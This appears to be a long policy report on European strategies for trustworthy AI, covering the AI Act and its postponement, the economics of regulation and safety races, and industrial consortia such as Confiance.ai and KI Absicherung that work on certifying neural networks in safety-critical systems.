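The White Paper led to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The Commission had also suggested a voluntary quality label for AI that was not high-risk, but the final Act provides only voluntary codes of conduct for such systems.

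### The Porter hypothesis

Economists had debated for decades whether strict rules can make firms more competitive. In 1995 Michael Porter of Harvard and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that offset some or all of the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that must cut its waste may find it was throwing away valuable material. They added that a country that regulates early can give its firms a head start if other countries later adopt similar rules.

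The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is only that regulation leads to more innovation. The strong version is that a firm gains more from the resulting innovations than it spends on compliance, leaving it better off than it would have been without the rule. If a company that sells software for screening job applicants spends €400,000 on required testing, and the tests lead to improvements that bring in €150,000 of extra profit, the rule has produced innovation but left the firm €250,000 worse off. Europe's selling point depends on the strong version being true, or at least on European firms gaining more than their foreign rivals.

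Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied to Porter that if such innovations were profitable, firms would already have made them. Porter thought managers often overlook opportunities. For AI, Akerlof's lemons problem suggests another answer. Testing may be unprofitable for a lone seller, but a rule that makes every seller test credibly can raise what buyers will pay across the whole market, provided the tests can distinguish good systems from bad ones.

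The environmental evidence supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis better than the strong one. In a 1997 study of American manufacturing, Adam Jaffe and Palmer found that higher compliance costs led to more spending on research, but they found little sign of more patents. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues reviewed two decades of studies in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) and found clear support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong one.

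Results from digital regulation are less encouraging. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have been worthless or abused their users' data, so the count may overstate the loss. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent just after the law took effect, but tended to keep the largest ones. This made the market more concentrated, whereas Villani had hoped the GDPR would loosen the hold of the American giants. Nobody can yet test the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in this way, because they do not apply until the end of 2027.

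### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through markets without any treaty. A multinational that wants to sell in Europe has to meet EU standards there. If extending compliance to the rest of the world costs less than maintaining a separate European version of its product, the firm will follow EU rules worldwide.

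For a general-purpose model, *s* is very large if a rule affects training, because the company would have to train a second model, and small if the rule affects a single feature that the company can switch off for European users. The theory therefore predicts that requirements for testing a model before release will spread more widely than requirements about how an application presents itself. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected the AI Act to have a worldwide effect in some areas, particularly on large American companies with high-risk systems.

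In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed a voluntary EU code that helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act, but Meta refused to sign. Users everywhere may benefit when a signatory tests a model more thoroughly, although several signatories had published safety policies before the code existed. Companies can also respond to EU rules by offering Europeans less, at least for a time. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and Apple delayed new AI features there.

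Even a complete Brussels effect would not give European firms an edge over their competitors. If an American company applies EU rules to all its products, it can advertise the same compliance as a German one. European firms would gain only if they could comply more cheaply, or if starting earlier had taught them to build better systems. The Brussels effect may still protect people outside Europe, so a funder concerned with safety has a reason to welcome it.

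### Whether buyers pay for trust

No study of actual purchases appears to show that buyers pay more for AI certified as trustworthy or switch to it from uncertified products. Vyhmeister and Castañé (2024), in *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI*, list easier market adoption among the advantages of making products trustworthy and explainable. They attribute this claim to early studies of a wider change in manufacturing and give no sales or price data for certified AI.

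Experiments suggest that a market for trustworthy AI could exist. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label raised their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) found that consumers in a choice experiment would pay more for explainable AI but not for environmentally friendly AI. Participants in both studies described what they would do or chose between hypothetical products, without spending any money.

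Market evidence is lacking partly because certification is new. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular system works. Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic both hold certificates under it, so it does not distinguish European suppliers. Large numbers of European consumers already use American chatbots that have no European quality mark.

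Governments also made it hard to check whether trustworthiness helps sell European AI. *Benchmarking National AI Strategies* (Heumann and Zahn, 2018) criticised national strategies for lacking concrete goals and indicators. Germany, for instance, could have tracked how often foreign customers asked for certified AI, or what premium they paid for it. Demand is easier to see in safety-critical industry, where the members of Confiance.ai and its German counterparts funded their own research.

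### From research networks to gigafactories

In 2020, after the experts' advice on research centres, the Commission put about €50 million from Horizon 2020, then the EU's main research programme, into four AI research networks and a project to coordinate them. One of the four, TAILOR, received about €12 million for the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. It had more than 50 partners, led by Linköping University in Sweden, so the average share was below €240,000, roughly enough to employ one junior researcher for a few years. The money was better suited to connecting existing groups than to building a large laboratory.

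TAILOR's researchers tried to combine machine learning with reasoning and optimisation. In such a system, a learned component might recognise objects in a scene while another applies explicit rules that engineers can inspect. The network grouped its work on trustworthiness under headings close to the experts' requirements, including robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy. The entry *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* in its handbook credits the guidelines with having "set the stage" for the field. The policy influenced how researchers presented their subject, though many had studied robustness and reasoning long before it.

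A later network, ELSA, began in 2022 under the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken and took on problems closer to certification, including how to guarantee that a learned system is robust. The EU and its member states also set up test facilities for AI in manufacturing, healthcare, farming and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million. Small firms can try out products there under realistic conditions before selling them, which directly supports the strategy of marketing European AI as trustworthy.

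National budgets did not always match the rhetoric about trustworthy AI. Von Thun's *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, an essay in the AI Now Institute's collection, reports that Spain planned to spend €600 million on AI between 2021 and 2023 but set aside only €8 million, or 1.3 per cent, for an ethical and legal framework. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes how France placed trustworthy AI alongside generative and energy-saving AI in a "competitive and sovereign technology offer" for 2022–25.

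In 2025 the Commission shifted its emphasis towards computing power and adoption. Its AI Continent Action Plan, published in April, included about €20 billion in planned public and private investment for up to five "gigafactories", which are data centres for training very large models. TAILOR's grant is 0.06 per cent of that planned investment. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October, with about €1 billion to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services.

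Warso (2026) argues in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that headline figures such as the €1 billion for Apply AI mostly repackage money the EU had already committed. The €1 billion comes mainly from Horizon Europe, the current research programme, and Digital Europe, which pays for digital infrastructure and skills. In December 2018, the Commission announced that it aimed to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from the same two programmes. The earlier figure was annual, so the new one adds less than it seems to. Warso compares the €1 billion for Apply AI with an OECD estimate that the EU's public and private sectors together spent about €224 billion on deploying AI in 2023, more than 200 times as much.

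Warso makes a similar criticism of the €200 billion that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in Paris in February 2025. The Commission's €50 billion came from existing programmes, probably with contributions from member states. Private investors pledged the other €150 billion over five years, on condition that Europe simplified its rules. Warso asks whether much of this private money would have been invested anyway, since venture capital for European AI firms rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025.

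Repackaged money can still pay for useful research. Warso sees the reallocation as a sign that the Commission is shifting its focus from studying AI to deploying it. But counting every announcement as new money overstates Europe's spending, and the totals do not show how much goes to safety.

### How the AI Act creates demand for research

Regulation can make private firms pay for safety research that they would otherwise neglect. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists attacks that developers must guard against, such as corrupted training data and deliberately misleading inputs. It does not define the appropriate level for a hospital scanner or a hiring tool. Standards bodies have to develop tests for that, and they need research to know which tests predict failures in use. The Act requires the Commission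 to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, much as Villani had recommended. Companies have a financial reason to pay for reliable tests, because ignoring the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The demand has limits. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance. They may prefer to hire consultants who prepare their paperwork rather than researchers who might find a fault. If weak tests satisfy the standards, firms have little legal reason to pay for better ones.

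The EU then postponed much of this demand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

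A start-up that sells robustness tests may expect most customers to sign up only when the law obliges them. If it costs €1.5 million a year to run, it needs another €2 million to survive a 16-month delay. Some firms in this position will find the money, and others will close or switch to other work. Manufacturers that have seen one postponement may also wait in case there is another, which would reduce demand by more than the change of dates suggests.

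Supporters of postponement argue that the tests were not ready. European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, so companies would have had to comply without agreed methods. They might have paid for legal advice and then paid again when the standards were published. On this view, the delay gives researchers time to influence the standards, provided that someone funds their work before it has customers.

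Two other sources of demand remain. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the omnibus did not postpone those duties. A revised product liability law, which member states must put into effect by December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software, including AI. This liability gives firms a financial reason to prevent harm whether or not the AI Act applies.

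### The dispute since the Draghi report

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He warned that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution, that about 70 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017 came from the United States, and that complex, overlapping rules held back European technology firms. A year later he called for the EU to pause the stage of the AI Act that covers high-risk systems until Europe better understood its drawbacks.

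Supporters of this turn can argue that it completes the trust strategy. The Commission promised excellence alongside trust in 2020, and a quality mark is of little use to an industry with few products to put it on. More computing power would help European firms build models, and simpler rules would let small companies spend less on lawyers. The Act's main requirements would still apply, but later and with better standards.

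Critics reply that Europe is giving up the one thing that set it apart. Before Draghi's report appeared, Von Thun argued that strict safety rules can provide the public trust needed for mass adoption, and that powerful firms had made "competitiveness" a synonym for deregulation. Warso objects that investors now set terms for cooperating with governments, and argues that governments should instead attach conditions to public money. Delay also rewards firms that were slow to prepare for August 2026, since they can put off work that better-prepared competitors have already paid for.

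Support for the trust strategy was shaky even before Draghi. France and Germany had promoted high standards as a commercial advantage in 2018, but in 2023 they joined Italy in opposing binding rules for the models on which other AI products depend, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The rules seemed likely to cost national champions money, and von Thun cites reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading French and German AI start-ups, had lobbied their governments heavily. Airbus and Renault, both members of Confiance.ai, were willing to pay for evidence that their own AI was safe, but objected to a law that covered the whole market. They signed an open letter in 2023 warning that the Act would endanger European competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

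Both sides say they want trustworthy AI, and they disagree mainly about whether the new dates will hold. If the duties take effect in December 2027 with demanding standards, the delay will have given researchers time to produce better tests. If the duties are postponed again, the European quality mark would depend on buyers who choose it voluntarily, and nobody has yet shown that they will pay for it.

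## Research consortia for safety-critical industry since 2018

Aircraft makers need evidence of safety even if customers won't pay extra for it, because an airliner cannot carry passengers without certification. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could cause a crash to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus, Thales and other manufacturers want to put neural networks into critical products, but they have no accepted way to show that a network is dependable enough. Since 2018 they have worked with public laboratories to look for a method, in research consortia partly funded by governments.

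### Why testing is not enough

Suppose that a flight computer's software fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then exp(−λ*T*). A tester who wants 99 per cent confidence that λ is below one in a billion must make the test so long that software at exactly that rate would have only a 1 per cent chance of getting through it:

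exp(−*T*/10⁹) = 0.01, so *T* = 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

That would take one machine about 525,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for more than 1,500 years without a failure. Any change to the software would mean starting again from zero.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for one failure. One apparent shortcut they examined is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have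 to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Neural networks trained on the same photographs could also fail on the same inputs.

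Certification authorities examine how developers designed and checked conventional flight software, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. This includes checking whether each piece of code traces back to a requirement and whether tests have exercised it.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

French public research had already helped Airbus with this kind of evidence for ordinary software. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because a number grew too large for its allotted memory, an error called an overflow. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the accident renewed interest in formal verification. Researchers at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a state-funded university in Paris, then built Astrée, a tool that proves the absence of overflows, divisions by zero and similar errors in C programs.

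Astrée works with ranges of values instead of individual ones. If a sensor reading lies between 0 and 100, twice the reading plus 10 lies between 10 and 210, which fits into memory that holds numbers up to 255. This rules out an overflow for every possible reading without running the program. However, working with ranges can cause false alarms. If a program subtracts a reading from itself, the answer is always 0, but an analysis that tracks only ranges allows anything from −100 to 100. If the program then adds 1 and divides by the result, the analysis warns of an impossible division by zero.

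Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, explain that Airbus, their employer, had to eliminate false alarms for both safety and industrial reasons. An engineer has to investigate every alarm, and could miss a real error among many false ones. The researchers added more precise analyses, including one for the digital filters common in control software. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), they continued until no false alarms remained on a family of Airbus programs of up to a million lines.

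ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines long, contained no run-time errors. It later analysed the A380's flight-control code in 14 hours without a false alarm. The proof covers only run-time errors, so a program that moved the rudder the wrong way could still pass.

The German company AbsInt now sells Astrée and says that Airbus has used it in development since 2003. Astrée also checked a version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft in 2008. The French state's research agency, ANR, then funded work on a successor, AstréeA, for software whose tasks can run in varying order, and Airbus supplied a 1.6-million-line example, according to ANR's *INS*. In this case, public money, a demanding customer and real industrial code produced a tool that aircraft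 engineers use.

### The CEA's case for trusted AI

The same approach is much harder to apply to a neural network. The network's calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, so proving that none of them overflows does little to show whether it will recognise a runway. Terrier (2023) describes this difficulty in *No Trust without regulation!*, written at the CEA, the public research body that grew out of France's nuclear programme. Engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by pointing to the requirement behind it, but they generally cannot do this for a neural network's settings, because its developers arrived at them by experiment.

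Terrier thinks that the AI community has paid too little attention to safety engineering and its standards. Users care about explanations and fairness, while certification engineers want to know about reliability, robustness and uncertainty. The CEA began a programme on trusted AI in 2018 to bring AI researchers and safety engineers together.

The usefulness of formal methods depends on the specification. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers can define the correct behaviour mathematically and check a network against it, though the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. A simulator can sometimes serve as the specification. Most image recognition tasks have neither a mathematical definition of correct behaviour nor a suitable simulator, so verifiers can only prove robustness.

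The CEA applied both kinds of check to a system for Technip Energies that deals with broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. The CEA says it proved that the system met its specification within a defined operating range and withstood realistic disturbances to its inputs. Terrier points out that prominent computer scientists once dismissed program verification as hopeless, and that certification procedures in aviation, railways and nuclear power now recommend it. He still describes the engineering of dependable AI as "in its infancy".

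### Confiance.ai

Terrier writes that the French government launched Confiance.ai because certifying AI would take more than adapting existing tools. The programme, whose name means "trust", began in January 2021 as the technical core of a Grand Défi ("grand challenge") on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. CEA-List (2021) defines these challenges as public investment programmes for disruptive technologies with high social and economic impact. This one was part of the national plan that followed the Villani report. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai*, the state chose SystemX, a technological research institute, to coordinate the work.

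ActuIA's *The Confiance.ai program reveals its first significant results* (2021) reported that the program had been allocated €45 million over four years, nearly four times the EU's grant to the TAILOR network. Nine of the 13 founding partners were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the CEA, the computer science institute Inria, and the technological research institutes SystemX and IRT Saint Exupéry.

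The state was open about its industrial aims. In IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), Bruno Bonnell, who ran the France 2030 investment plan, said the purpose was to turn excellent French AI research into industrial leadership. The partners also promised a "sovereign" set of methods and tools that would make French companies more competitive. Yet they published many of the tools as open source and hoped to make the method a global standard, so foreign competitors can use them too. These aims are consistent only if French companies gain from learning the method first, or from a standard that matches how they already work.

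#### How the partners chose and tackled problems

The partners proposed the use cases. The first six were understanding road or other scenes from a camera, inspecting welds, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, visual checks in industry, and collision avoidance for drones. A poor forecast of liquid air demand would probably only cost money, while a failure in collision avoidance could kill people, so *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's subject as both safety-critical and business-critical systems.

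The founders set the practical problems, and eleven laboratories joined through a call for work on the scientific problems that stood in the way of solving them. Most of this work took the form of doctoral projects. A separate call sought start-ups and small firms.

Mattioli and colleagues set out the engineering method as it stood after the first year. For a system that inspects welds from photographs, it would work roughly like this:

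1. Engineers state what the system must do and define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work, such as the types of steel and the lighting.
2. They specify the data. With four types of steel, three levels of lighting and five kinds of defect, there are 60 combinations, and the photographs have to cover all of them, including the rare ones.
3. They divide the photographs into three separate sets, one for training the network, one for adjusting its settings, and one for testing the result.
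4. They test robustness and other required properties as well as accuracy, and go back to training if the results are poor.
5. After installation they monitor the system, because a new camera or a different steel could take it outside its domain.

Defining the domain reduces the number of situations that engineers have to test, but Mattioli and colleagues warned that a valid demonstration could still need millions of samples in the worst case. They considered formal verification and simulation promising but immature.

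Renault's case shows why a company would want the method. Renault had already established that AI could inspect welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to rely on the system, especially for critical welds. The partners tested the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring in the programme's first end-to-end evaluation of the method. IRT SystemX calls the tools "perfectly applicable" but gives no error rates and does not say whether the managers changed their minds.

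#### Counting gas bottles in the snow

Air Liquide, which supplies industrial gases, used cameras and AI to count bottles for its inventory. Rain, snow and darkness caused counting errors. The company could have collected and labelled many more photographs taken in bad weather and trained its model again. Instead, it used generative AI to alter the images before they reached the model:

- One step removed water droplets and snowflakes from the picture.
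- Another turned night scenes into daytime ones.
- The existing model then counted the bottles without further training.

Air Liquide reported fewer errors during night shifts and precision above 98 per cent. In its technical sense, precision is the share of objects counted as bottles that really are bottles, so it doesn't account for bottles the system missed. The generative model that alters the images could also erase a bottle along with the snow, or invent one. Such errors are tolerable in a stock count because employees can repeat it. A manufacturer that altered images in the same way for a camera watching for pedestrians would have to show that the alteration never removes a person.

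#### Conformal prediction

Engineers can often work around an unreliable prediction if they know how far to trust it. Confiance.ai's tools therefore include some for measuring uncertainty. Conformal prediction, a widely used technique for this, turns a single prediction into a range with a known chance of containing the right answer.

In an invented example, a model forecasts daily demand for liquid air. Engineers compare its forecasts with actual demand on 99 days that were not in its training data, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The 90th smallest is 12 tonnes, so if the model predicts 200 tonnes for tomorrow, they report a range of 188 to 212 tonnes. If tomorrow resembles the other 99 days, a range built this way has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the actual demand, because tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and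 90 of those places are within the limit.

Engineers do not need to know how the model works to use the method, which makes it attractive for neural networks. For a model that inspects welds, the output would be a set of possible answers. The weld passes if the set contains only "sound", and a person checks it if the set contains both "sound" and "defective".

The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all days, so the range could fail on most of the coldest days and still meet it. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, so a camera fault or an unusual winter could invalidate it. Nor does the method solve Butler and Finelli's problem, because guaranteeing at most one miss in a billion with a finite range takes at least 999,999,999 calibration examples. In aviation, the method can help decide when a network should hand over to a simpler system, but engineers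 need other evidence that the whole aircraft is safe.

### After September 2024

The programme ended in September 2024, leaving a method and a catalogue of tools for nine engineering activities, from managing data to evaluating robustness. The partners had already begun to turn these into services. In a later report, ActuIA listed compliance tools from Airbus Protect, consulting from Sopra Steria, a specialised master's degree, and plans for a start-up that would sell software for managing AI components.

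The European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains the open-source tools. The French government's *France 2030* (2025) announced it as a foundation during the Paris AI summit, with partners from Germany, Greece, Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* describes the association as pursuing European autonomy and a "third way" for AI. Having American and Canadian partners is compatible with that aim as long as autonomy does not mean self-sufficiency.

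In June 2026 SystemX launched a four-year successor, Trust in AI Systems (CSIA). IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) presents it as an extension of the method to generative and hybrid AI. Hybrid AI combines a neural network with explicit rules, as in TAILOR's research, or with a physical model. For instance, a hybrid model of a ship's movement could learn from data while staying consistent with known equations of motion. CSIA plans about ten use cases, including a chatbot for searching past flight data, a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures, and a system that proposes routes for ships.

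Four of the six industrial partners at the launch, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales, were among the original nine companies. The other five of the nine, Airbus, Renault, Valeo, Air Liquide and Atos, had not joined, though the project remains open to new members. SystemX expects the partners to use the results to comply with the AI Act. Its announcement came a month before the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties and gave their date as August 2027, so the partners have more time than they planned for.

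#### Results so far

No independent evaluation of Confiance.ai seems to have been published. The closest is a November 2025 report on the national AI strategy by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office (available from Vie publique). It describes the work on embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI as serving industrial policy in sectors where France is already strong, and says that trust helps AI models compete and spread. The auditors judged the progress on trust to be real, but their passage on trustworthy AI does not discuss Confiance.ai. Most of the achievements it lists, such as French places in EU-funded test facilities, are successful bids and new institutions, which show that France is active in the field but not that any system has become safer.

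The budget for the strategy's second phase allotted more money to building AI components than to testing models. The government planned to spend €221 million from its France 2030 investment plan on these three subjects. Almost two-thirds, €140.5 million, was for embedded AI components, advanced chips and related research facilities. Another €36 million was for evaluating AI models and their security, but the government had committed none of it by the end of June 2025. Other work, including an €18.4 million open platform for embedded AI, may also have improved trustworthiness.

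Certification has moved slowly too. None of the partners appears to have announced a safety-critical product that an authority certified on the basis of the programme's methods. In 2022 Confiance.ai agreed with VDE, a German technical organisation, to create a Franco-German label for responsible AI, and after the programme ended its members were still working towards a European one. In 2026 SystemX described the relevant aviation standards as "emerging". The lack of certified products does not prove that the programme failed, because an authority must first decide what to accept. But the partners originally justified the programme by the use of AI in critical systems, and they have yet to show a result there comparable to Astrée's.

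### DEEL, KI Absicherung and ARIAC

Confiance.ai drew on DEEL, an existing Franco-Quebec programme. In Toulouse, DEEL brought Airbus and other companies together with IRT Saint Exupéry and the university AI institute ANITI, which receives French state money. In Quebec, aerospace companies, the Canadian federal research council and a provincial aerospace research body shared the cost. Industry supplied the general problem of how to certify machine learning, but academic researchers had room to work on the mathematics.

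Some of that work builds robustness into a network from the start. DEEL researchers published software for training networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. If such a network reads a railway signal and scores "stop" 0.8 higher than any other answer, a disturbance smaller than 0.4 cannot change its answer, because it can lower the "stop" score and raise another by less than 0.4 each. The guarantee takes almost no extra computing, but the restriction can make a network less accurate, and a drop of rain on the lens may change an image by far more than 0.4.

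DEEL also published PUNCC, an open-source library for conformal prediction, and a 2021 white paper on the obstacles to certifying machine learning. Mattioli and colleagues drew on the white paper when they described Confiance.ai's method, so the later consortium built on DEEL's open results.

Germany's KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") project ran from 2019 to 2022 and focused on a single use case, pedestrian detection. Its partners studied how a carmaker could justify trusting a neural network with this task. The federal economics ministry paid about €19 million of the roughly €41 million budget, and the companies and other partners covered most of the rest. Volkswagen led the consortium with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and Bosch, Continental and Valeo took part. The German car industry association had helped set the agenda.

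The researchers wanted to build a structured safety argument, which divides a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. To support the claim that a network detects people who are partly hidden, they could generate artificial street scenes in which they knew how much of each body was visible, then measure how detection declined as less was visible. This produces better evidence than one overall accuracy score, but it depends on the artificial scenes resembling real streets, and nobody can list every way they might differ. The partners published many of their methods, including in an open-access book in 2022, but a carmaker still has to make the argument for its own vehicle.

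The Belgian region of Wallonia took a more academic route. TRAIL links the universities and research centres of French-speaking Belgium, and the regional government funds its main project, ARIAC, with €32 million. That is about €8.60 per inhabitant of the region, compared with less than €0.70 per person in France for the Confiance.ai allocation. The region aimed to build local skills, and much of the money went to doctoral students.

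The research was correspondingly varied. *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* (Albert, Balfroid and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study that ARIAC helped to fund. It began at a TRAIL workshop, where 25 AI researchers compared three explanations of why a system had recommended a film. The first came from a fixed template, the second was a language model's rewording of the template, and the third was written by a language model from a graph of facts about the films. Participants tended to prefer the third because it was more detailed and pleasant to read.

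The language model often added unchecked details that were not in the graph. Explanations that people like may therefore be less faithful to how the system reached its recommendation, which would be a serious fault in a medical or industrial system. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that a study of 25 participants with widely differing opinions is not conclusive. It is still useful to anyone who writes requirements for explanations, and a consortium run by aircraft makers would probably not have commissioned it.

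### Whose problems the consortia solve

A critic can object that the French and German states helped large companies solve problems the companies had good reason to solve themselves. All nine industrial founders of Confiance.ai were established companies, and no founding organisation represented passengers or factory workers. Airbus, through its subsidiary Airbus Protect, and Sopra Steria now sell services in the same field. If only Renault gained from a better weld inspection system, taxpayers would have little reason to contribute.

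The partners can reply that nobody can study certification without real products, industrial data and engineers who know what a certification authority will ask. Astrée became useful because Airbus supplied code and insisted on removing the last false alarm. The most valuable results are also shared. A method for specifying training data helps makers of cars, ships and aircraft, and by Arrow's reasoning each would be reluctant to pay for it alone. Outsiders can also download the open-source tools. This reply is convincing for general methods but weak for improvements to one company's system. The association could strengthen it by publishing how many companies outside the consortium use the tools, and for what.

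The consortia have also been slow to take on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Confiance.ai was still working with specialised systems, and CSIA began only three and a half years later. *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, treats the move from specialised to general-purpose AI as a paradigm shift. The institute shares the industrial motive, arguing that safe AI is Europe's best way to stand out because the United States and China have a lead that Europe will struggle to close. But it also calls for research on how to specify human preferences for AI systems, a part of alignment that it describes as strategic and almost unexplored. This question hardly arises for a specialised system that inspects welds, because its purpose is clear even if its accuracy is uncertain.

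Industrial researchers can answer that aircraft and factories pose dangers today, and that an operator seldom needs a general-purpose model to do everything. The operator can confine the model to one task, restrict its actions, and test it within those limits. CSIA's flight-data chatbot will be a modest trial of this approach. Users can ask it anything, in any wording, so engineers cannot list its inputs as they would list types of steel and levels of lighting. But they can check its answers against the flight records, a reference that developers of a general-purpose assistant often lack.

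## What AI companies fund and what they leave to governments

Developers of general-purpose models fund much of the research on making those models safe. They have commercial incentives to address some dangers, but not all. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, examined the limits of these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than they would prefer.

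### When safety research pays

A company that sells an assistant for drafting insurers' letters has good reason to study why models make things up, because customers will cancel their contracts if the assistant invents policy terms. A policyholder who loses money may sue, and a run of bad cases may lead a regulator to impose rules on the whole industry. Staff give the company another reason, because sought-after researchers can choose an employer whose products they are not ashamed of. Askell and colleagues think such concern for others nearly always favours caution. They still analyse companies as if only profit mattered, to study a pessimistic case, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

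Customers can reward safety only if they can judge it, and neural networks are harder to judge than the used cars in Akerlof's example. Customers could wait for failures to appear after release, but someone would have to suffer those failures first. The company may not know how risky its product is either. The people harmed are often not the customers. For example, when a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the software's mistakes harm the defendants.

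Liability law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company owns. For example, a company worth €50 billion might have a 1 per cent chance of causing €1 trillion of damage, and be able to remove that risk for €2 billion. The expected damage is €10 billion, so society gains from the precaution. The company's expected loss is only €0.5 billion, so its owners do better without the precaution. Regulation could close this gap, but officials need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and companies can move to countries with weaker ones.

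### A race with two teams

Competition gives developers another reason to test less. If being first is worth more than being second, a developer that spends a month testing loses a month of its lead and also pays the testers' wages. When one developer cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals have reason to do the same, and all of them may end up in roughly their old positions with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive enough to prevent a race to the bottom.

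Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model. It has these parts:

- *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
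- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. A team that then cut to 0.4 would win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its AI would work in only 40 per cent of those cases, so its expected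 payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, each has half the expected payoff it would have with full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

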